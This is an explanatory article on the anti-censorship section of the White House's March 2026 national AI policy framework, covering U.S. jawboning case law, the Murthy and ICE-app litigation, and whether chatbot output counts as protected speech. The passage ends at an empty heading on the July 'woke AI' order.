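# The Anti-Censorship and Free-Speech Section of the White House's March 2026 AI Framework

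## What the framework asks Congress to do about censorship

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short list of recommendations for AI law that the Trump administration published on 20 March 2026 and addressed to Congress. Its fourth section, titled "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech", is 86 words long and opens with a statement of principle. In it, the administration asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing technology companies over content, and to give Americans a way to seek redress when federal agencies try to censor AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide.

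The framework began with an order that President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 8 told his special adviser on AI, David Sacks, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a recommendation for a uniform national AI law. They presented the result in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* (2026). Trump's order listed what the eventual law should achieve, including that "censorship is prevented". He did not say who the censor was, and where he complained in the order of distorted AI answers, he was criticizing state law. In the framework released three months later, the White House treated the federal government as the censor to be restrained.

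The framework is four pages long, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. Its seven sections cover children's safety, communities (mostly electricity prices, scams and national security), intellectual property, censorship, innovation, the workforce, and preemption, which is the overriding of state law by federal law. Only two of the 27 recommendations concern censorship. Still, Sacks included it in the "5 Cs" he used to promote the policy, along with child safety, communities, creators and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026).

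*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the White House framework as a nonbinding list with no directives for the executive branch. The framework therefore does not itself prohibit officials from pressuring AI companies. Kratsios told Fox News that he wanted the proposals in law "this year", but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the chance of near-term adoption was remote, partly because the White House had supplied no legislative language and 2026 was an election year.

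### How a model's answers take shape

The products at issue are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank on free expression, treats chatbots as the most visible example of generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content in response to a user's prompt. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and writes its answers one piece at a time. People can influence those answers at several points. The developer chooses the training text, and the model picks up its facts, its gaps and, to some extent, its attitudes. The developer then tunes the model by giving it sample answers to imitate, or by rating its attempts and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. This tuning shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including what it refuses and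 how it handles political questions. Whoever runs the finished product can also add standing instructions before every conversation. Users normally don't see these instructions, and a company can change them in an afternoon. Finally, separate filters may block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user.

People make choices at each of these steps, so they have already shaped a chatbot's answer before any official intervenes. This makes censorship of a chatbot harder to define than censorship of a newspaper, where an editor can point to the paragraph an official struck out. Official pressure is also hard to detect from outside, because a user who gets an evasive reply can't tell whether the cause was the training text, the company's own caution, or a request from the government.

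### The coercion clause

In the first recommendation, the White House asks Congress to bar the federal government from forcing AI companies and other "technology providers" to "ban, compel, or alter content" because of "partisan or ideological agendas".

The clause would restrict only the federal government, which on a plain reading includes everyone from the president to a junior agency official. It would not cover state or city governments, foreign regulators, or companies that choose for their own reasons to suppress a point of view. A governor who threatened a chatbot company over its answers, for example, would not break a law that followed this wording.

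The framework asks Congress to protect "technology providers," a broader group of companies than the document's title suggests. The White House did not define the term, but it would include search engines and social networks, and perhaps app stores and firms that rent out computing power. The term also isn't limited to American firms, though Congress could add that limit.

The framework's list of prohibited acts is worded clumsily, since read literally, the provider does the compelling. It must mean that officials may not force a company to remove, produce, or change content. For a chatbot, demanding that a filter block a topic would be a ban, demanding a standing instruction to recite the official line would be compulsion, and demanding that the model be retuned until it answers differently would be alteration. Crossan and colleagues mention only pressure to "suppress lawful content", which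 leaves out much of what is new here. Officials who want to control a social network ask for removals, because it mostly carries what other people write. With a chatbot, they can also ask for particular statements, because it writes the content itself.

The clause covers only coercion. Officials could still criticise an AI company, argue with it, or ask it to make changes. Courts have spent decades working out when a request becomes a threat, and the White House proposed no test of its own. It also did not address whether refusing to buy a company's products can count as coercion, which is a large omission because the government is a customer of AI companies.

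The clause also covers coercion only if it is based on "partisan or ideological agendas", and few officials would describe their own agenda that way. An official who forces a company to drop an answer about vaccines will cite public health, and one who wants an answer about a war changed will cite national security. Congress would have to decide whether courts should accept the stated reason or examine whether it was the real one, and how much a plaintiff must prove about the official's motive.

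The motive test is also hard to apply to the administration's own July 2025 order on "woke AI", which makes ideological neutrality a condition for language models that federal agencies buy. An official enforcing that order can say the demand has no ideological agenda because it takes ideology out of the model. A company selling the model may well reply that deciding what counts as neutral is itself ideological. The framework's wording doesn't help settle which of them is right.

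### The redress clause

The second recommendation is that Congress provide "an effective means for Americans to seek redress" for agency efforts to "censor expression on AI platforms" or to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". Unlike the first, it protects the public, and its wording covers both what people express on a platform and what the platform tells them. Users would seem to have a complaint if a company blocked their prompts or posts at an agency's request, or if they received an answer that an agency had dictated.

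The two recommendations don't match. The coercion clause applies only to coercion with an ideological motive, while the redress clause applies to any agency "efforts" to censor or dictate. If Congress copied both into a statute, people could seek redress for conduct that the statute did not forbid, such as a health agency's polite but persistent campaign to get a chatbot to change its advice. But the redress clause is narrower in one respect, because it covers only agencies, while the coercion clause covers the whole government. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging what agencies do. A new law that used the word without defining it might not cover a demand that came from the president personally.

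The White House may not have meant anything by these differences. The recommendations are requests, and whoever drafts a bill will have to choose.

"Effective means" is the vaguest phrase in the section. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) that people can already sue the federal government in some settings, especially for a court order or a declaration of their rights, but that these remedies may look patchy to someone who alleges that federal pressure on an AI company suppressed lawful speech. The firm expects either a new statutory right for individuals to sue or a special process for complaints and review. A lawsuit brings a judge, sworn evidence and access to the government's emails, while a complaint process might produce only a letter from the agency accused of the pressure.

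If Congress chose lawsuits, it would have to decide whether a successful plaintiff could get money or only a court order to stop the pressure. Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has consented. Congress would also have to decide whether an AI company counts among the "Americans" who may sue. The company is the most likely to know about the pressure and have proof of it, but it may also have the most to lose by suing a government that regulates it or buys from it.

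Ordinary users face a different obstacle, which Congress can't simply remove by statute. Under the Constitution, a person who sues in federal court must have standing: an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article from another law firm, predicts that suits under the redress clause will have trouble meeting this requirement. The article relies on *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that states and social media users who objected to federal contacts with social media platforms lacked standing, because they had not shown a clear causal link between the government's actions and what the platforms did, or a substantial risk of future injury. A chatbot user would have to connect an official's action to a specific answer from the model. That would be hard to do with only a screenshot, because so many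 people shape a model's answers at so many points. The word "efforts" adds to the difficulty. If an agency tried to dictate an answer and the company refused, the user received the same answer as before and has no obvious injury.

### What the section leaves out

The words "bias", "woke", "neutral", and "truth" do not appear in the framework. Their absence is surprising because the administration had spent the previous year attacking politically slanted AI, and secondhand accounts obscure it more often than anything else about the section. The recommendations would not require any company to make its model neutral, test it for political lean, or explain how it handles political questions. A company could deliberately build a left-wing or right-wing chatbot without violating them, and the coercion clause would protect it from federal officials who tried to force a change for partisan reasons.

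People on different sides noticed related gaps in the framework. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants Congress to set federal AI standards under which Americans benefit from AI "without politically biased outputs". The framework contains no such standard. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) lists transparency, along with algorithmic bias and discrimination, among the subjects that are strikingly absent. The censorship section would not require officials to disclose what they had asked AI companies to do. Without such a requirement, many of the people the redress clause is meant to help would never learn that they had grounds for complaint.

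The section's opening sentence is broader than either recommendation. In it, the White House declares that the federal government must defend free speech and prevent the use of AI to "silence or censor lawful political expression or dissent", but doesn't specify whose use of AI it means. The sentence could cover a federal agency or a state police force that uses AI to find and punish critics, or a social network whose automated moderation removes political posts. If it covers private companies, it is in tension with the coercion clause, because a government that stops a company from moderating content is also telling that company what to publish. The two recommendations avoid this problem by dealing only with federal conduct, but a legislator who wanted to regulate the companies could still quote the opening sentence in support.

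The White House's accompanying announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), is looser still. It repeats the opening sentence and adds that AI must not become "a vehicle for government to dictate right and wrong-think", which fits the recommendations well. It then promises guardrails so that AI "can pursue truth and accuracy without limitation". That promise is much closer to the campaign against woke AI, and nothing in the framework corresponds to it. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably expect rules about the accuracy of models.

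### Press accounts and the missing audits

Several summaries led readers to expect something of the sort. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) explained the censorship provision as a response to conservatives' allegations that technology companies are biased against them. Politico's *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress* (Haslett and Miller, 2026) listed "political bias within models" among the issues for the new national rulebook.

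Bloomberg Government's explanation is plausible as an account of the politics but misleading about what Congress would enact. Sacks told Fox News that the framework would protect First Amendment rights "from AI censorship", a phrase that makes the AI, or its maker, sound like the censor. CSET also connects the section to the administration's earlier complaints about ideological bias in models, and suggests that a statute limiting executive power over AI content could protect those priorities from a later president. But the recommendations would give the company behind a chatbot a new defence against the government, while a conservative who thinks the chatbot slights conservatives would get nothing from either recommendation unless a federal official was behind the slight.

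Other accounts described the section more accurately. The law firm Orrick's *White House releases national AI policy framework* (2026) described the aim as "preventing government censorship of AI platforms", and *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, also put the word "government" before "censorship". The White House's heading omits that word, but the two recommendations include it. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded that the framework treats censorship mainly as a problem of government coercion, and that the proposal would protect private developers from regulation of speech. The firm then linked the section to the administration's worry that states will impose "woke" constraints on AI. That worry runs throughout the December order, but the censorship section does not mention the states.

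The claim that the framework requires audits of AI systems for political bias is a more serious mistake. The confusion probably comes from a document with nearly the same name. Two days before the White House published the framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which her office announced in a press release titled *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her draft requires third-party audits to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) compares the two texts, and the audits appear only in Blackburn's. Title VIII of her 291-page draft would require them annually for high-risk systems.

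The published framework contains no aud requirement, although one report attributed audits to the White House. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) stated that Blackburn's version would require them "like the White House draft". That story is dated 19 March, a day before the framework came out, and refers to a draft then being discussed privately. An earlier White House text may have contained audits that were later removed.

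### Speech clauses elsewhere in the framework

The White House is less consistently opposed to government control of content in other sections of the framework. In the first section, on children, it asks Congress to require AI services likely to attract minors to have features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks for "age-assurance" requirements, which are checks on a user's age, such as a parent's confirmation. A rule that a chatbot must respond differently to a teenager who talks about suicide is, on its face, a federal requirement to alter content. The coercion clause doesn't cover it because the rule's purpose is neither partisan nor ideological. This is probably the best argument for the motive test, since a flat ban on federal pressure over content would have conflicted with the section on children.

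The same section cautions Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and open-ended liability. The White House's stated reason is to avoid excessive litigation, but the advice also matters for speech, because a company that can't tell what the law forbids has good reason to block more than it must. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has long been difficult to define content that the law can keep from children but not from adults, and that courts have halted some earlier age-check laws.

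In the section on intellectual property, the White House suggests a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a person's voice or likeness. It wants clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other expressive works, and asks Congress to prevent people from abusing the law to "stifle free speech online". The concern here is censorship by private individuals, such as a politician who uses the law to get an unflattering imitation taken down. CSET warns that parody and satire may be hard to tell apart from unlawful replicas. Reason doubts that the leading bill, the NO FAKES Act, respects the White House's warning about abuse, since it would hold platforms liable for hosting replicas. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House was nonetheless offering to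 support that bill, together with the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, in exchange for a block on state AI laws. Free-speech groups objected.

The White House also asks Congress to build on the Take It Down Act, the 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Reason repeats a warning from its writer Elizabeth Nolan Brown that an administration could easily use that law for jawboning, which means informally pressuring a company to change the speech it carries or produces. Although taking down such images is not an ideological project, an official who can legally threaten a platform for that purpose can hint at the threat for another, without putting anything in writing.

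## When government pressure on a company becomes censorship

The First Amendment's text mentions only Congress, but courts apply it to federal, state and local officials alike. It does not bind private companies. If a company trains its chatbot to avoid a subject, or a social network deletes a post, users may have a claim under a contract or a consumer law, but not under the Constitution. Many people call such decisions censorship, which is fair in everyday speech, but in constitutional law censorship requires the involvement of a government official.

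The hard cases involve an official who gets a company to suppress speech that the official could not lawfully suppress directly. The company usually has its own reasons to comply, and officials are free to complain about what companies publish, so courts have to decide whether the official was complaining or making a threat.

### From persuasion to threat

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could investigate publications and recommend prosecutions but could not ban publications or punish anyone itself. The commission wrote to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesale distributor for most of the state, listing paperbacks and magazines it considered objectionable for readers under 18, among them *Peyton Place*. It thanked the company in advance for its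 "cooperation", reminded it of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and told it that the police had the lists.

Silverstein received at least 35 of these notices. He stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually came by to ask what he had done. Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) describes a similar claim from 1956, when a state commission on comic books assured legislators that the issue was "not censorship but one of self-defense". The Court rejected Rhode Island's argument and held the whole system unconstitutional. It reasoned that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats"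 of prosecution.

The publishers brought that case, although the commission had never written to them. The Supreme Court explained in a footnote that they could sue because a distributor who loses a few titles rarely has enough money at stake to go to court, so the violation might otherwise go unremedied. If officials ask an AI company to change a handful of answers, the company is in much the same position as Silverstein, the distributor.

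The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which it decided unanimously in May 2024 (FindLaw, 2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members, and the insurers later admitted that some of it was illegal. After a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she raised technical violations unrelated to the group and offered to overlook them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She then sent every insurer and bank she regulated a letter encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties and later paid a $5 million fine.

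A lower court had considered the letters even-handed in tone and the meeting ordinary law enforcement. The justices read the events together, and because the case had not reached trial, they assumed the NRA's account was true. Under their test, a court decides whether an official's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress speech. They approved four factors that lower courts use as a guide, none of them decisive: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

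Under this test, an offer can be as coercive as a threat. The Court quoted a brief from the federal government's lawyers, who saw no constitutional difference between threatening to prosecute a company that refuses and promising to "look the other way" if it complies. The insurance was illegal, but this did not help Vullo, because officials may not use a genuine enforcement power selectively to punish a viewpoint. Both points matter to AI companies, which deal with the government as regulator, prosecutor and customer. But Vullo allegedly offered leniency, and the decision does not settle whether it is the same kind of inducement to offer a federal contract on condition that a model answers in a certain way.

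Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in a separate opinion that coercion is not itself a First Amendment violation. Governments coerce companies every day, for instance by enforcing tax law. A court must also find that the coercion abridged somebody's speech, and with a chatbot this raises the question of whose speech the output is.

### The Covid-19 messages and the standing problem

The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, concerned far more numerous and varied messages. In 2021, White House officials questioned Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, about vaccine misinformation, pushed them to suppress certain content and sometimes recommended policy changes. One official, annoyed by what he saw as Facebook's lack of transparency, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople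 publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts.

Other contacts were milder. Facebook approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for authoritative information, and platforms often asked the agency to check claims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency forwarded reports of false election posts, usually with a note that it would take no action regardless of what the platform decided.

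Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. In July 2023 a federal district judge in Louisiana ordered a long list of officials to stop even "urging" or "encouraging" platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed the order to coercion and "significant" encouragement. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because no plaintiff had standing.

Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which governs future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause at least one platform to restrict at least one plaintiff's speech. Past censorship counted only as evidence of that risk. To use it, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it.

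Most of the evidence did not link the platforms' restrictions to White House pressure. Facebook had expanded its Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began communicating with it, and platforms had first restricted the three doctors in the case in 2020. Two of the doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter or LinkedIn but relied on messages about Facebook, and nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist whom Facebook had restricted, came closest to showing a link, but she could not show that the harm was likely to recur, because the intense contacts of 2021 had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

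The *Murthy* plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people whom the platforms had silenced. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" and required a concrete, specific connection between listener and speaker. That is discouraging for chatbot users, who are mostly listeners. But a chatbot writes its answer for the person who asked, so a user who could prove that an official had altered that answer would have a more personal injury than a reader who missed a stranger's post.

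Because the justices found no standing, they had no power to decide whether the officials had broken the law. They also expressed no view, in a footnote, on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right legal test. *Murthy* therefore did not settle whether the Biden administration's conduct was lawful or whether it was censorship. Justice Samuel Alito, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that Hines had standing and that the pressure, though subtler than Vullo's, was just as coercive.

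### The January 2025 order and the settlement

Trump adopted the plaintiffs' view on his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", he said the Biden administration had "trampled free speech rights" by pressing social media companies to suppress speech it disliked. He barred federal officers from taking part in any conduct that unconstitutionally abridges citizens' speech, forbade agencies to spend resources on it, and told the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies.

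The order changed little about what officials may do, because it prohibits only conduct that was already unconstitutional and offers no test for telling persuasion from coercion. It gives nobody a right to sue, and another president could revoke it. The investigation covered only the Biden years. The framework's call for legislation makes more sense given these limits, since only Congress can write a prohibition that outlasts a presidency and lets private people enforce it.

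The order had a larger effect on litigation. The district court had allowed the Missouri plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing, but it paused that work in February 2025. Two of the doctors left the case to take jobs in the health department, one as director of the National Institutes of Health, which was a defendant. On 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published the framework, the remaining parties signed the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The judge also signed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

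For ten years, the decree bars the surgeon general, the CDC and the cybersecurity agency from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing their moderation decisions. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false. If officials break the terms, the court can order them to retract a statement, but only after the plaintiffs complain to the agency and wait at least fifteen business days. The decree does not bind the White House, whose messages were the most aggressive in the record, and it benefits no AI company.

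Senator Eric Schmitt, who filed the original suit as Missouri's attorney general, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). This contradicts the decree, whose terms state that it is not an admission of any allegation. The Justice Department (2026) had better support when it cited the district court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some plaintiffs, although the Supreme Court had said that many of that court's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

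*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the government's side "wanted to lose" once the administration had changed, because a decree gave it an official-looking document to quote against its predecessor. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she worked at the Stanford research centre that helped run a project flagging election posts to platforms. But she is plainly right that a settlement between parties who agree with each other does not test the legal claims.

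### Why the injured rarely win

Someone who suspects secret pressure needs the emails between the agency and the company. Plaintiffs normally get such documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, but they must usually first file a complaint plausible enough, including on standing, to survive dismissal. The Missouri plaintiffs had unusually extensive early discovery and still could not match the government's messages to the platforms' deletions. Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that challenging backdoor censorship had become "a lot harder" after *Murthy*.

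Suing for money would avoid part of the problem, because plaintiffs would not have to predict future harm. The Supreme Court remarked in *Murthy* that if the plaintiffs had sought compensation, the cause of their past injuries would have been "the whole ball game". But the main statute that lets people claim damages for constitutional violations, Section 1983, covers state and local officials. Against federal officials, people must rely on a remedy that the Supreme Court created in 1971 and now rarely allows. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it refused to extend that remedy to First Amendment retaliation. So a victim of federal pressure can usually seek only an injunction, which requires proving that the pressure will recur.

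The NRA got no damages, even against a state official. When its case went back to the lower court, the Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025) gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier decisions made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. The court relied on the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's speech, as Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reported. Earlier cases had concerned pressure over expressive activity such as publishing, while Vullo's pressure concerned underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National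 Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

A state official who pressured an AI company over its chatbot's answers would have a weaker claim to immunity, because the pressure would directly concern speech. The gap remains for federal officials. The framework's redress clause and a later bill, the JAWBONE Act, are meant to close it.

### Pressure from both parties

Republicans had begun to apply the *Murthy* complaint to AI before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, staff of a House Judiciary subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which alleged that the Biden administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. The report cited the administration's efforts to make developers reduce bias and misinformation, federal grants for tools that detect misinformation, and cooperation with foreign regulators. It urged the government to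 stay out of developers' decisions about bias and misinformation.

The subcommittee's report is better evidence of a policy the subcommittee disliked than of coercion. Much of what it described was open policy. Leading AI companies had publicly signed voluntary commitments in 2023 that included research on harmful bias. A company may sign such commitments because it fears regulation if it refuses, so calling them voluntary doesn't rule out coercion. But under *Vullo* a court would look for something that a developer could reasonably take as a threat, connected to particular speech. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking technology companies for their communications with Biden officials about AI, which suggests that his staff did not yet have messages like those in *Murthy*.

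In September 2025, Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), publicly pressed companies to act against Jimmy Kimmel after the ABC host made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast, adding that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. Within hours, Nexstar, which owned ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a large merger, announced that it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it.

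This is a strong case of coercion under the *Vullo* factors. Carr led the agency that licenses the stations, he mentioned consequences, and the companies reacted at once. He denied threatening anyone and attributed the suspension to Kimmel's ratings. He could also point out that the FCC has lawful power over broadcasters because, unlike newspapers or AI companies, they hold licences that require them to serve the public interest. But Vullo had lawful power over insurers too. Several Republicans objected, including Senator Ted Cruz, who compared Carr's words to a mobster's. ABC put Kimmel back on the air within a week without going to court, so no court ruled on the episode.

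Disputes over apps that track immigration officers have reached the courts. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding" that it remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting the locations of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Apple removed it. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation filed with a law firm, opens with Bondi's announcement. In *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, Calvert (2026) wrote that after *Murthy* and *Vullo* a case like Aaron's was a matter of "when—not if".

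The government argued in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 24 April, that Aaron had not established standing for his coercion claim against the attorney general. A standing argument had also succeeded in *Murthy*. A month before this reply, the same department had settled with the Missouri plaintiffs, who the Supreme Court had ruled lacked standing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* lists the case as ongoing.

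A parallel suit in Chicago moved faster. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", and her co-plaintiff, Kreisau Group, made Eyes Up, an app that archives footage of immigration enforcement. Facebook removed the group and Apple removed the app. The plaintiffs sued in February 2026, and Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction on 17 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The Miami Herald reported that he relied on several statements by Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, which he called "intimations of a threat" of prosecution.

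Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred officials from any action, "formal or informal, to demand or pressure" Facebook to suppress the group. The order is broader than the Missouri decree, which covers only threats and direct control. The government settled in November 2026 and agreed to make the injunction permanent, as The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported.

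Rosado had an advantage that most victims of jawboning lack, because officials had boasted about their role. Bondi had announced that Facebook removed the group after her department contacted the company. Without such statements, Rosado would have had to use Facebook's internal records to connect the removal to government pressure, as the *Murthy* plaintiffs tried to do. The result doesn't guarantee that Aaron will win, because an app that shows where officers are now gives the government a more serious safety argument than an archive of what they did earlier.

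### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

All these cases concerned things that people had written, said or built. A chatbot's answer has no human author in the usual sense. If it isn't speech, an official who forces a company to change it might not violate the First Amendment.

AI companies rely above all on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided on 1 July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts, partly to protect conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform exercises editorial judgement, much as a newspaper does, when it chooses what to include in a feed and how to rank it. A state may not override those choices to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

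The argument carries over to chatbots fairly well. A developer that writes rules for its model, rates sample answers and decides what the model should refuse is making choices about expression, arguably more of them than a platform that sorts other people's posts. The argument is weaker for individual answers, because no employee chooses or even sees them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a version of this problem in her *Moody* concurrence. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what counts as hateful. Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

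A second argument is based on the audience's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. It relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to find that the foreign propagandists had any. By that reasoning, restricting a model's answers could violate the rights of the people who read them, even if the model has no rights.

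Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, made this argument when Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

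Other courts have decided cases without answering the question. In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, applying the usual rules about fault, including First Amendment protections for people who publish about public figures. In California, a federal judge struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes in a case brought by the maker of a parody video. That is the easiest kind of case, since a person who makes a video with AI and publishes it is plainly speaking.

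In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, summarised the ruling as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, and thought the ruling badly wrong. If judges treated chatbots the same way, a company's refusals, which follow rules that people wrote, might have more protection than its answers. Anthropic's 2026 suits against the government instead claim retaliation for what the company itself said.

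Congress could pass a statute that would protect AI companies from federal coercion even if courts eventually shared Conway's doubts. The statute could use the wording of the framework's coercion clause, which refers to "content". That word covers a chatbot's answer whether or not the Constitution treats the answer as speech.

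## What the administration means by "woke AI"

The administration was complaining about slanted AI more than a year before it released the framework. On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but did not define either phrase or attach a rule to it. In most of the order, he told officials to review what agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

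The sentence had no legal force, but it was about all AI developed in America. Six months later the administration turned it into a rule covering only the AI that federal agencies buy.

### The Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025 and archived by AGORA, includes a passage on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, headed "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". In it, the administration promised that government policy would not interfere with building AI for free expression, and that the AI the government buys would reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". These promises are hard to keep together. Officials can avoid interfering with expression by leaving models alone, but to check for social engineering, someone in government has to examine a model's answers and decide which of them come from an agenda.

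One of the passage's three recommendations was that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps companies find and reduce the risks of their systems. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, treats this edit as part of a programme of top-down censorship. That is too strong for the edit itself, because the guide is the government's own document and no company has to follow it. But a developer who relies on the guide may stop testing for problems it no longer mentions. It is also strange for an administration that demands truthful AI to remove misinformation from a list of AI's risks. It probably did so because Trump and his allies associate the word with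 the Covid-19 pressure campaign described above and regard it as a pretext for suppressing speech.

Another recommendation was for the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The remaining one, which Trump acted on the same day, was to change federal purchasing rules so that the government contracts only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

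### The July order and its target

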